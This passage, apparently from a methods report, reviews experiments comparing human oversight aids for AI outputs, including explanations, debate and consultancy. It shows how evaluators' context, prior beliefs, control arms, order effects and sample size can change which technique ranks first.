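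In the group without an explanation, 83% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one, so explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. Warren and colleagues credit access to evidence with helping people judge the AI whatever explanation they received, but every group had that access, so the experiment couldn't measure how much it helped. The experiment also doesn't contradict the earlier finding that adding reasoning and verdicts can do harm, because nobody saw evidence without a verdict.

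### Overselling and underselling a model

People often hear about a model's ability from advertising or benchmark scores before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects their opinion of the model afterward. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each person first saw a page that described either that model or a weaker or stronger one from the same company. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model on an image, a job application message and a set of humorous acronyms.

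Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read a deflated one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model people used, not on the description. The misleading descriptions would therefore not have changed a ranking of models by quality of work, but they might have changed a ranking by users' impressions.

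Because only a weaker model can be oversold and only a stronger one undersold, two thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model in its family and two thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. The oversold group still came away with the better impression, which makes the lasting gap more striking. The imbalance also makes it harder to interpret differences in how the groups worked. On the acronym task, for instance, the oversold group's submissions stayed closer to the model's own wording, which could reflect greater trust in the model or the kind of output a weaker model gives.

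In comparisons of oversight techniques, the risk is greatest when evaluators rate how helpful or trustworthy each one is. If the instructions call one assistant "experimental" and another "advanced", the ratings may partly reflect those words. Jain's experiment avoided this in its assisted arms by giving every version of the assistant the same title and warning. Participants in the study by Morabito and colleagues were making things with a model and had no errors to catch, so it remains unknown whether an inflated description would also make evaluators miss more of an AI's mistakes.

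## Accounting for what evaluators already know and believe

Evaluators' own knowledge and beliefs affect a comparison just as context does, but researchers often have no record of them. Suppose evaluators already know a share k of the answers, and two techniques lead them to the right answer on shares s₁ and s₂ of the rest. The gap in accuracy between the techniques is then

(1 − k) × (s₁ − s₂).

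If evaluators already know 80% of the answers to a set of two-choice questions, a technique that is no better than a coin flip on the rest still scores 90%, and one that is right on 70% of the rest scores 94%. If they knew none of the answers, the same techniques would score 50% and 70%. Knowledge gained during a study also narrows the gap between techniques. In Jain's study, practice made raters good enough on their own that evidence stopped helping them.

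False beliefs can also change the order. One technique may be better at protecting evaluators who start out right, and another at correcting those who start out wrong. If c is the share who start out right, K the share of those who stay right, and C the share of the others who end up right, then

accuracy = c × K + (1 − c) × C.

This has the same form as the formula for the AI's error rate. If one technique has the higher K and the other the higher C, the ranking depends on c.

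### Predicting a model that is usually right

People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. For example, the argument "all birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) suspected that a similar habit distorts simulatability tests, in which people predict a model's answers. If the model is good, people can often predict its answers just by giving the ones they think are true.

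Their models read a passage from Wikipedia and answered a question by picking out a phrase. The good model had learned the task properly, and a medium model scored about 20 points lower. The researchers trained a poor model to take the last word of the question and answer with the first place it appears in the passage, so knowing the true answer is little help in predicting what that model will say.

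They compared two feature attribution methods, both of which highlighted the highest-scoring words. Plain gradients score each word by how much a small change to it affects the model's output, as Saliency maps do for pixels. Integrated gradients add up these effects along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

In the first experiment, 123 Mechanical Turk workers marked the phrase they thought the model had chosen, and then saw its actual choice. Some passages contained a distractor, a sentence written to fool models but not people. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The researchers treated each person's first 15 questions as training, so their main results exclude those questions.

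| Model and passages | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradients, all questions | Integrated gradients, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ordinary | 45 | 79 | 84 | 82 | 71 |
| Good, distractors | 38 | 49 | 52 | 57 | 46 |
| Poor, ordinary | 16 | 69 | 58 | 64 | 34 |
| Poor, distractors | 12 | 72 | 63 | 63 | 36 |

People who saw no explanations relied on their own beliefs. When predicting the poor model's answers on ordinary passages, they gave the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's actual answer only 16% of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after every question.

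In the main results, integrated gradients lead with the good model and plain gradients lead with the poor one. González and colleagues report that the gap with the poor model was significant, and warn that a team testing only a good model could choose the wrong method. However, the ranking reverses only when the training questions are left out. When all questions are included, plain gradients lead with both models, and the model's quality changes only the size of the lead.

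People answered about 35 questions each. Those using integrated gradients got roughly 54% of the good model's answers right during training on ordinary passages and 84% afterward, while those using plain gradients fell from about 86% to 79%. The researchers suggest that people take longer to learn to use integrated gradients. If so, the ranking depends on how much practice people get as well as on what they believe.

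Other features of the experiment make the reversal uncertain. Each condition had only about ten people, and the significance tests compared average scores by question, so they did not account for differences between people. Besides disagreeing with people's beliefs, the poor model differs from the good one in following a one-step rule, which plain gradients may happen to display well. The distractors make the good model disagree with people without changing the model, and they did not reverse the order. The highlights also stayed on the screen while people made their predictions, so label leakage may have contributed to the scores.

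In the second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they expected to perform better. They chose correctly between the good and poor models 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, which was not a significant difference. Between the good and medium models, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to chance (p < 0.001 for the difference between methods). In that comparison, about half the comments from people using integrated gradients were complaints about irrelevant highlighted words, compared with about 15% with plain gradients.

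This result is stronger than the one from the prediction task, but a large gap opened where there had been no clear difference, so the ranking did not reverse. People can spot an absurd model from almost any highlights, but they need more informative ones to tell apart two models that both look sensible. Integrated gradients may still reflect the model more faithfully, and González and colleagues note that engineers might find them more useful than crowdworkers did.

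### A familiar task and an unfamiliar one

Knowledge can also make an explanation more useful. Someone told that a model's prediction depended on a defendant's prior arrests can consider whether that is reasonable. Few people could do the same if told that a prediction about trees depended on soil type.

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared two such tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. For each of 32 cases, people made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction, and then made a final one. They saw one of four kinds of explanation, or none:

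- Feature importance shows which features matter most to the model in general.
- Feature contribution shows how much each feature pushed this particular prediction up or down.
- Nearest neighbors are similar cases from the data.
- Counterfactuals are changes to the case that would have changed the prediction.

The researchers judged explanations by whether they helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it only when it was right. According to the extended version of the study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, many explanations achieved none of these aims on the less familiar task. On the more familiar task, feature contribution explanations achieved more of them, even when the model was complex.

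A team that tested only the forest task could therefore have dismissed a method that helps people in a field they know. The ranking did not reverse, since no method that won on the forest task lost on the crime task. We also cannot conclude from these experiments that knowledge alone caused the difference, because crime and forestry differ in many other ways. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and someone can feel they understand why people reoffend without being able to predict it.

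This kind of confidence still matters because it affects when people overrule an AI. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues describe people weighing the AI's information against their own intuition, which may come from knowledge of the field, experience with the task or recognizing a pattern.

### Debate among people who disagree about COVID-19

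For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers screened 650 people and selected 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones. The judges assessed specific claims from a set that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o served as debater or consultant and could cite sources. The consultant's side was assigned at random. The table shows the judges' accuracy, in percent, before and after each debate or consultancy, over 448 of each.

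| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 (p < 0.01) |
| Skeptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 (p = 0.2) |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 (p < 0.01) |

Debate's lead varied in size with judges' beliefs, but the ranking stayed the same. The variation in size is uncertain, because a test of whether debate's effect depended on the judge's beliefs gave p = 0.13.

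Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points but raised skeptical judges' accuracy by 5. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer about 60% of the time when a consultant argued against it, compared with 39% for skeptical judges. The paper describes judges as often resisting consultants who disagreed with them, but judges switched to the consultant's side in about 60% of such cases and were too easily persuaded more often than they were stubborn.

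The two groups were about equally accurate at the start, so their general views did little to predict whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may still wrongly reject the claim that homemade masks filter less than surgical ones. A study that records only general attitudes can therefore miss the beliefs that affect its scores.

Judges' confidence in their initial answer was more informative. Debate led consultancy by about 20 points among judges who started with low confidence, 10 among those with moderate confidence and 7 among those with strong confidence. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence but only 33.3% of those with strong confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the strongly confident group, though the difference from debate was not significant. Judges with firm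 false beliefs seem harder to correct, and debate's advantage is least certain among them.

### Correcting errors and protecting right answers

Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics in science and technology to test whether debate works when people have only weak beliefs. They first asked people about a general topic, such as whether anyone had developed supersonic aircraft, and then about a specific claim, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. After the debate or consultancy, people answered the specific question again.

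As reported earlier, debate raised accuracy significantly and consultancy did not. The published percentages also show how many people kept or changed their answers:

| | Started right and stayed right | Started wrong and ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 34 of 38 (89%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 23 of 41 (56%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Consultancy corrected about as many wrong answers as debate did, and the 6-point difference is well within chance. Debate's advantage came from helping judges keep their right answers. The mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment showed the same pattern. They kept 87% of their right answers with debate and 64% with consultancy, but corrected 43% and 42% of their wrong ones.

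These figures also let us correct for the debate group's lower starting accuracy. If half of each group had started out right, the formula would give 62.3% for debate and 48.6% for consultancy, a lead of about 14 points instead of 9. By the same formula, consultancy would lead if fewer than about 15% of people started out right, but that threshold depends on the 6-point difference, which may be noise.

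The ranking by confidence is different. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. A team that measured only evaluators' confidence would have preferred consultancy, even though it did not improve their accuracy.

### Using AI judges in place of people

AI judges are cheap and can repeat a test thousands of times, but their prior knowledge differs from people's. Before any debate, Carro's human judges were right on about 48% of the specific claims, while the AI judges without assigned beliefs were right on about 80%.

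Among these AI judges, debate raised accuracy for GPT-5.2 and lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4, though the drop was not quite significant. Accuracy also fell for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief, to create judges that started out wrong. The next table compares the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and the human judges before and after, in percent.

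| Judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People with a true general belief | 61.7 → 70.2 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
| People with a false general belief | 20.0 → 44.4 | 37.5 → 34.4 |
| Claude, no assigned belief | 85.3 → 79.0 | 84.4 → 76.6 |
| Claude, assigned a true belief | 91.4 → 93.4 | 92.0 → 75.0 |
| Claude, assigned a false belief | 13.1 → 8.1 | 11.0 → 21.0 |

Among people, debate came out ahead in both belief groups, but the groups were too small for either lead to be certain. With Claude, debate came out 18 points ahead when the assigned belief was true but 13 points behind when it was false. Both gaps are large for roughly 200 judgments per cell, though they cover only 100 different claims.

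Averaging over the two assigned beliefs gives 50.8% for debate and 48.0% for consultancy, which nearly hides the reversal. If a share m of the judges had the true belief, the techniques would tie when 18.4m = 12.9(1 − m), or m ≈ 41%. Which technique won would therefore depend on how many judges the experimenters gave each belief.

However, instructing a model to hold a belief is a poor imitation of the model having one. The models were instructed to respond from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Claude may have kept the false belief because it was following the instruction to respond from that point of view. Other models given false beliefs differed from Claude and from each other. Debate lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%.

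Small models also strongly preferred whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B, with no assigned belief, was right 74.4% of the time before the debate. After the debate, it was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first and 42.4% when it came second. A team that always put the true claim first would have concluded that debate helps this judge, and one that always put it second would have concluded that debate greatly reduces its accuracy. Carro and colleagues ran every debate in both orders.

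AI judges sometimes reproduce the human ranking. In the COVID-19 study, debate beat consultancy for people and for all four kinds of AI judge. GPT-4o without an assigned personality was also nearly as accurate as people with debate (69.8% against 70.1%), but it agreed with the human judge in only 67.9% of debates. Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated, so GPT-4o's errors overlapped only partly with people's. Giving the model a human judge's demographic details and beliefs raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5% but did not make it agree with people more often in debates.

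The suitability of AI judges depends on who will do the judging in practice. If a particular model will supervise another AI system, that model is the right evaluator to test, and results from people or a different model may not apply. If people will do the judging, AI judges are useful for finding faulty questions or confusing instructions before the main study. Using AI judges to rank the techniques requires evidence that people would rank them the same way, preferably from human judgments of every technique on a sample of the same cases. Matching people's average accuracy with one technique is not enough, because a model can respond quite differently to another.

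### Measuring, balancing, recruiting or choosing unfamiliar material

The most direct way to record what evaluators believe is to ask for their answer and their confidence before they use the technique. Researchers can then distinguish evaluators who corrected an error from those who gave up a right answer, as in Carro's data. The question has to be about the case itself, because people's general beliefs are only a rough guide to what they believe about a specific case. In Carro's human experiments, the two matched 67% of the time.

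Asking evaluators for their own answer first takes time and may change what they do. Someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it, or may pay closer attention than a user who goes straight to the AI's output. A team could check for this by leaving the question out for a random subset of evaluators in each arm.

Balancing beliefs ensures that a study includes enough people who start out wrong, but it can require screening many people. The COVID-19 researchers kept about one in ten of the people they screened. Carro and colleagues instead randomly discarded some responses from the larger belief group when the groups were uneven. They balanced general beliefs only approximately, and starting accuracy on the specific claims still differed by 10 points between debate and consultancy.

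A balanced sample may also differ from the people who will use the technique. If 80% of future judges had mainstream views, the COVID-19 results would imply a lead for debate of 0.8 × 15.2 + 0.2 × 4.7, or about 13 points, compared with 10 in the balanced study. If studies report each group separately, readers can calculate the lead for their own mix of judges.

Recruiting by expertise is the best choice when the technique is meant for experts, but experts are scarce and expensive, and they differ from laypeople in more than knowledge. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) addresses this last problem by comparing doctors with computer science students on two kinds of task: reading chest X-rays, which only the doctors had learned to do, and telling butterflies apart. The researchers made both groups knowledgeable about one of the butterfly tasks, so they expected no difference between the groups there.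 If doctors and students respond differently to explanations of X-rays but alike on the butterflies, medical knowledge is a more likely cause than a general difference between the groups.

Studies using unfamiliar material are cheaper because almost anyone can take part. González and colleagues also suggest invented settings, such as recommending medicines to aliens, about which nobody has prior beliefs. Unfamiliar material makes it harder for people to score well without the technique, but it can also remove the knowledge they need to use it. Many explanations achieved none of their aims on Wang and Yin's forest task, but a doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis would have relevant knowledge. Unfamiliar material suits tests of techniques for overseeing AI work that nobody involved understands well, but it could rank the wrong technique first when experts will be working in their own field.

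## Designing a comparison that varies the context

A study that keeps the context fixed can rank oversight techniques only for that context. To find out whether the order would change, researchers have to vary the context deliberately and test every technique in each version of it. Suppose a publisher uses an AI to summarize long reports and wants its reviewers to catch the wrong summaries. It could give them quotations that another AI has picked out of the report, or a critique that another AI has written. A design for comparing the two has five steps:

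1. State the use the ranking is for.
2. Write down everything evaluators will see, including the instructions and the pay.
3. Pick the two or three context items most likely to change the order.
4. Cross those items with the techniques, so that every technique appears in every combination.
5. Assign evaluators to the combinations at random.

### From the intended use to a set of cells

The publisher's reviewers will approve each summary or send it back. They can open the report but have only ten minutes, and most of the summaries will be correct. Researchers can work out the task, the mix of cases and the measure of success from this description.

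Researchers who have to simplify the task should keep the part that matters for the intended use. For people who must decide when to rely on an AI, Liao and colleagues suggest testing whether an explanation helps them recognize an uncertain prediction. Other uses require different tests, since an engineer looking for bugs needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, while a layperson may prefer a shorter, less faithful one.

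For the second step, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) offers a way to check that nothing is missing, which is to ask whether a perfectly rational person could work out the best decision from what the study provides. That person would need to know the available choices, the possible outcomes, the payoff for each combination of choice and outcome, and enough about how often each outcome occurs.

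One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. Someone who puts the probability of a delay at q should book when

0.5(1 − q) − q > −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q,

which is true when q is below about 36%. If both mistakes cost the same and both right choices earned the same, the threshold would be 50%. People who don't know the payoffs have to guess them, so two people could learn exactly the same thing from an explanation and still decide differently.

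Hullman and colleagues found 39 studies that concluded people made bad decisions with AI assistance. Only 10 gave participants in at least one arm enough information to identify the best decision. Researchers may have good reason to withhold the AI's error rate if real users won't know it. If they do, they can still report which technique led to more right answers, but they can't attribute a low score to bias or poor reasoning.

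Two questions help with the third step. Will the item differ between the study and the intended use, or from one user to another? Is there a reason to expect it to help one technique more than the other? In the publisher's case, the answer to both is yes for access to the report. Reviewers who can search it have less need for quotations but may still need a critique.

Researchers need to vary the AI's error rate only if they expect it to change how people behave. Otherwise, they can use the crossover formula to calculate the ranking at other error rates.

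Each cell is one technique, or the unaided arm, in one combination of context items. A design with two techniques, an unaided arm, and two context items that each have two versions has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. A third two-version item doubles that to 24, so few teams can vary more than two or three items.

In the last step, a computer should assign each new participant to a cell at random, with all the cells running over the same period. Every cell should draw its cases from the same pool. The instructions should be the same across cells, except where the context item requires a change.

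### Chatbot answers with and without the user's situation

Two studies have made this kind of comparison, although they rank AI systems rather than oversight techniques. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, examined questions that leave out something a good answer depends on. For example, the best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for someone with high blood pressure. The researchers had AI models write follow-up questions with possible answers, then chose one answer to each follow-up question to describe an imaginary user's situation.

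People compared answers from three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the judges received information about the user's situation. In the second, only the judges received it. In the third, the models also received it before writing their answers. Three people compared the answers to each of 100 questions for every pair and setting, giving 2,700 ratings. The researchers assigned the settings at random and had AI judges do the same comparisons. The table shows the percentage of questions each model won by majority vote, with the first-named model first. The rest were ties.

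| Models | Judges | No one knew the situation | Only judges knew | Models and judges knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | AI | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | AI | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | AI | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

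Telling only the human judges about the user changed none of the three orders, though Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9. Two of the orders changed when the models were also given this information, but the models then wrote new answers, so the judges were no longer comparing the same answers. The equivalent in a study of oversight techniques would be rewriting the explanations for each context.

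The study also lacks a fourth cell, in which judges who don't know the situation compare answers written for it. With that cell, Malaviya and colleagues could have separated the effect of the new answers from the effect of what the judges knew.

The samples were small for detecting reversals. Each human result rests on about 80 to 90 questions with a clear majority. GPT-4o went from 9 points behind to 20 ahead, and Gemma from 15 behind to 15 ahead. Each change is about two standard errors, but of the four individual gaps, only GPT-4o's 20-point lead is that large. The data are therefore better evidence that the gaps changed than that the order truly reversed.

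Telling only the AI judges about the situation reversed two rankings and turned a tie into a lead for Llama. However, the judges' instructions changed too. Judges who weren't told the situation had to say which answer was better, while those who were told had to check each detail of it and choose the answer that took more of them into account. The new wording could have caused some of the reversals. A cleaner design would use the same wording in both settings or vary it separately.

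### Translations judged by the sentence or by the article

In 2018, researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Their evaluators had judged one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether evaluators would still find no difference if they judged whole articles.

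Professional translators compared the system's translations with human ones. Four saw the Chinese original and chose the version that better expressed its meaning. Four others saw only the English and chose the version that was better English. Both groups judged single sentences and whole articles.

| Question | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentences | 103 | 19 | 86 |
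| Meaning | Articles | 74 | 22 | 104 |
| English | Sentences | 66 | 36 | 106 |
| English | Articles | 44 | 57 | 99 |

On meaning, the result for single sentences is best described as a tie, because the machine's lead was not significant (p = 0.24), but the human translators led on whole articles. On the quality of the English, the human translators led on both sentences and articles. Some errors are visible only when evaluators see the whole article. In one six-sentence article, for example, the machine translated the name of the same app in three different ways.

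The researchers intended no one to judge a sentence from an article they also judged in full, but some assignments overlapped by mistake. They therefore excluded the sentence judgments of two people in each group. On meaning, the two people they kept favored the machine by 103 to 86, while the two they excluded favored the human translators by 98 to 76. Reading the full articles may have influenced the excluded pair, or they may have had different standards.

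The two remaining evaluators also preferred the human translation more often when judging articles than when judging sentences (58% versus 46%, excluding ties). The change therefore isn't just a result of whose judgments were counted, though this comparison rests on only two people. Researchers who assign cases by computer can check for overlap before anyone starts.

The choice of evaluators also mattered. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports a separate test in which two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked translations of 299 sentences. Both groups ranked the human translations first, but the lead over machine translation was larger among the professionals and statistically significant only in their rankings.

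### Control arms

A technique can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality. Each control arm tests a different one.

| Control | What evaluators get | What it rules out if the technique does better |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The case and the context | People would have done as well alone |
| Answer alone | The model's answer, without the technique | The benefit came from seeing the answer |
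| Placebo | A random or irrelevant explanation in the same format | The benefit came from having something to read, or from another clue on the screen |
| Leakage baseline | Only the information that might leak | The technique worked by giving the answer away |
| Accepting the AI's answer | Nothing, because researchers can calculate the score | Human review added nothing |

Classes-as-concepts, which only names the class, is a leakage baseline. The random and irrelevant explanations in the second fraud study were placebos.

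The choice of control group can change the conclusion. In the *Beyond Satisfaction* experiment (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people learned to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. They practiced on ten scenarios with real explanations, placebo explanations or none, then took a test without help. People who had seen real explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but their errors were not significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations (p = 0.07). They earned significantly larger bonuses than both groups, based on the same answers.

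The researchers would have found a clear benefit on both the bonus and the size of the errors if they had used only a placebo arm, but on the bonus alone if they had used only a no-aid arm. Participants rated the placebo explanations as satisfying as the real ones, so the researchers could not have told from ratings alone which kind was useful.

A placebo arm also controls for side effects of the display. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, only the two explanation groups saw the AI's text box. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared. People without explanations never saw the blurring, so it could have caused a difference between them and the others. A placebo group would see the same blurring as the group with real explanations.

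Researchers can also control for leakage by adding information one step at a time. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to estimate how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. The judges' accuracy was 35.8% with only the forecast and the input data, 41.7% when they also saw feature attributions and the model's past error rates, and 39.2% when the researchers added a written explanation of this information. The explanation added nothing compared with the correct control, which has the same numbers without the text. Comparing the last figure with the first would suggest that it helped slightly. The researchers never showed the explanation without the numbers, because the text would have leaked them.

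### A placebo that scored 60%

Every context should include the control arms, because their scores can change between contexts too. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) shows why with an experiment in which 796 people from Mechanical Turk compared two models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. In each of ten trials, they saw both models' predictions for one listing, the size of each model's error, and a bar chart of the features that mattered most to each model. They then chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings.

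The researchers crossed four kinds of explanation with two kinds of data, for eight groups of about 100 people. The placebo was a chart of random importances. Ridge and lasso are simple models that add up weighted features, and their charts showed those weights. The researchers used SHAP, the family of methods that includes TreeSHAP, to explain a separate pair of models. One version of the data had 19 numeric features, and the other had eight more, mostly categories such as room type. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

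| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

The placebo scored 60.2% on the larger set of features, although its charts contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, despite instructions not to rely on it. Always choosing that model would be correct in five of the ten trials with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, very close to the placebo's scores.

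SHAP's 69.5% is almost 20 points above chance but only about 9 above the placebo. Lasso's 54.3% is above chance but 6 points below the placebo, so its charts may have distracted people from a useful clue.

Ridge and SHAP also swap places between the two versions of the data. SHAP's 23-point lead with 27 features is far too large to be chance, but ridge's 2.5-point lead with 19 features could be chance. The size of the gap clearly changed, but the reversal is uncertain.

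Even the change in size may not be due to the explanations, because people in different arms compared different models. With 27 features, the two models explained with SHAP scored 0.65 and 0.29 for accuracy, while the two ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46. People with SHAP therefore had to tell apart two models whose accuracy differed much more. Researchers could avoid this problem by explaining the same two models in every arm.

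### One technique per person or several

In a between-subject design, each person uses one technique, while in a within-subject design, each person uses several and researchers compare each person's results across techniques. The within-subject design cancels out differences in ability between people, so the study needs fewer of them. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), about 30% of user studies of explanations had within-subject designs.

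The main risk is carry-over, when using one technique changes how people perform with the next. For example, they may learn a skill or lose trust in the AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that people who saw an AI make more errors used it less afterward. If technique A exposes more of the AI's errors than technique B, people who use A first may trust the AI less when they use B.

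Researchers usually have half the participants start with A and the other half with B, which is called counterbalancing. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, show that this removes the bias only if carry-over is equal in both directions. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, calculate what happens otherwise. Let τ be A's true lead, c_A the average effect of having used A first on the later score with B, and c_B the reverse. Then A's measured lead is

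- τ in the first period,
- τ + (c_B − c_A) in the second,
- τ + (c_B − c_A)/2 when researchers average the two.

Suppose people score 70% with A and 66% with B if they have used neither before. Those who use A first learn to check quotations, which raises their later score with B to 76%. Those who use B first learn nothing from it, so they still score 70% with A. Even with perfect counterbalancing, the averages would be 70% for A and 71% for B, and the worse technique would rank first.

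Many researchers test for carry-over and average the two periods if they find none. Liu and Zhang advise against this. Under fairly general conditions, the test detects carry-over less often than a test of the first period alone detects an equally large difference between the techniques. They recommend arguing from the subject matter that carry-over should be equal, then reporting how unequal it would have to be to change the conclusion. By their formula, only a carry-over difference of more than 12 points could reverse an averaged lead of 6.

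Ho and Min advise against these designs for estimating average effects unless practical limits leave no better option. Liu and Zhang endorse them, having found that many published conclusions would survive plausible amounts of carry-over. But they write for political scientists, whose experiments often compare two wordings of a survey question. An oversight technique can teach people how to check an AI's work, so carry-over is probably a bigger problem here. A waiting period won't necessarily help. Medical researchers can wait for a drug to leave the body, as *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) notes, but people may keep a skill they have learned.

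Carry-over is unequal when the context is information. People who have learned which fault to look for can't forget it for the second half of the study, while people who start without the hint can receive it later. Hints, error rates and access to source material for the same case should therefore vary between people. Techniques should too, unless suitable evaluators are scarce. In that case, researchers can counterbalance the order of the techniques and report the first period separately, since it is a valid between-subject experiment by itself.

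The order of cases matters even when each person uses only one technique. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals with labels from a simulated AI, 21 of them wrong. Half the participants saw all the errors first, and half saw them last. People who had studied entomology trusted the AI significantly less if the errors came first. The order made no significant difference to novices, who probably missed many of the errors. A study with experts should therefore randomize the order of cases for each person and might also fix how many errors appear early.

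### How many people to recruit

Teams often plan for enough people to detect a gap between two techniques, then find that they have too few to tell whether the context changed it. To detect a gap of d between two arms with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of independent judgments needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d².

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With accuracies of about 70% and a gap of 10 points,

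n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 330.

A change in the gap involves four cells, two techniques in each of two contexts, and the random error in all four adds up. To detect a difference of 10 points between the two gaps, each cell needs

n = 7.85 × (4 × 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 660.

That is twice as many judgments per cell and twice as many cells, so the study needs four times as many judgments altogether.

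These figures assume that every judgment is independent, but 30 judgments from one person provide less information than one judgment from each of 30 people. If each person makes m judgments, and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person, researchers have to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 30 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. The table applies it to a design in which each person stays in one cell.

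| Goal | Independent judgments per cell | Actual judgments per cell | People per cell | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point gap in one context | 330 | 809 | 27 | 54 |
| Detect a 10-point change in the gap between contexts | 660 | 1,617 | 54 | 216 |
| Detect a 10-point lead for A in one context and for B in the other | 433 | 1,061 | 36 | 144 |

The last row covers a reversal, which requires both leads to be significant. With 330 independent judgments per cell, each test would have an 80% chance of success, but both would succeed only 64% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 89% power for each test, which means replacing 0.84 with 1.25 in the formula. This reversal needs fewer people than the change in the row above because going from 10 points ahead to 10 behind is a 20-point change. A reversal from 5 points ahead to 5 behind would need about 570 people.

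The correlation is usually unknown before a pilot study, and it strongly affects how many people are needed. At 0.15, detecting a 10-point change in the gap would take about 470 people instead of 216. Asking each person for more judgments has limited benefit, because with a correlation of 0.05, any number of judgments from one person is worth at most 20 independent ones.

A study also needs enough cases. Dinu and colleagues found that differences among their ten examples affected accuracy more than almost anything else in the experiment. If all 216 people judged the same 30 summaries, the ranking might hold only for those summaries, so the publisher should draw from a larger pool.

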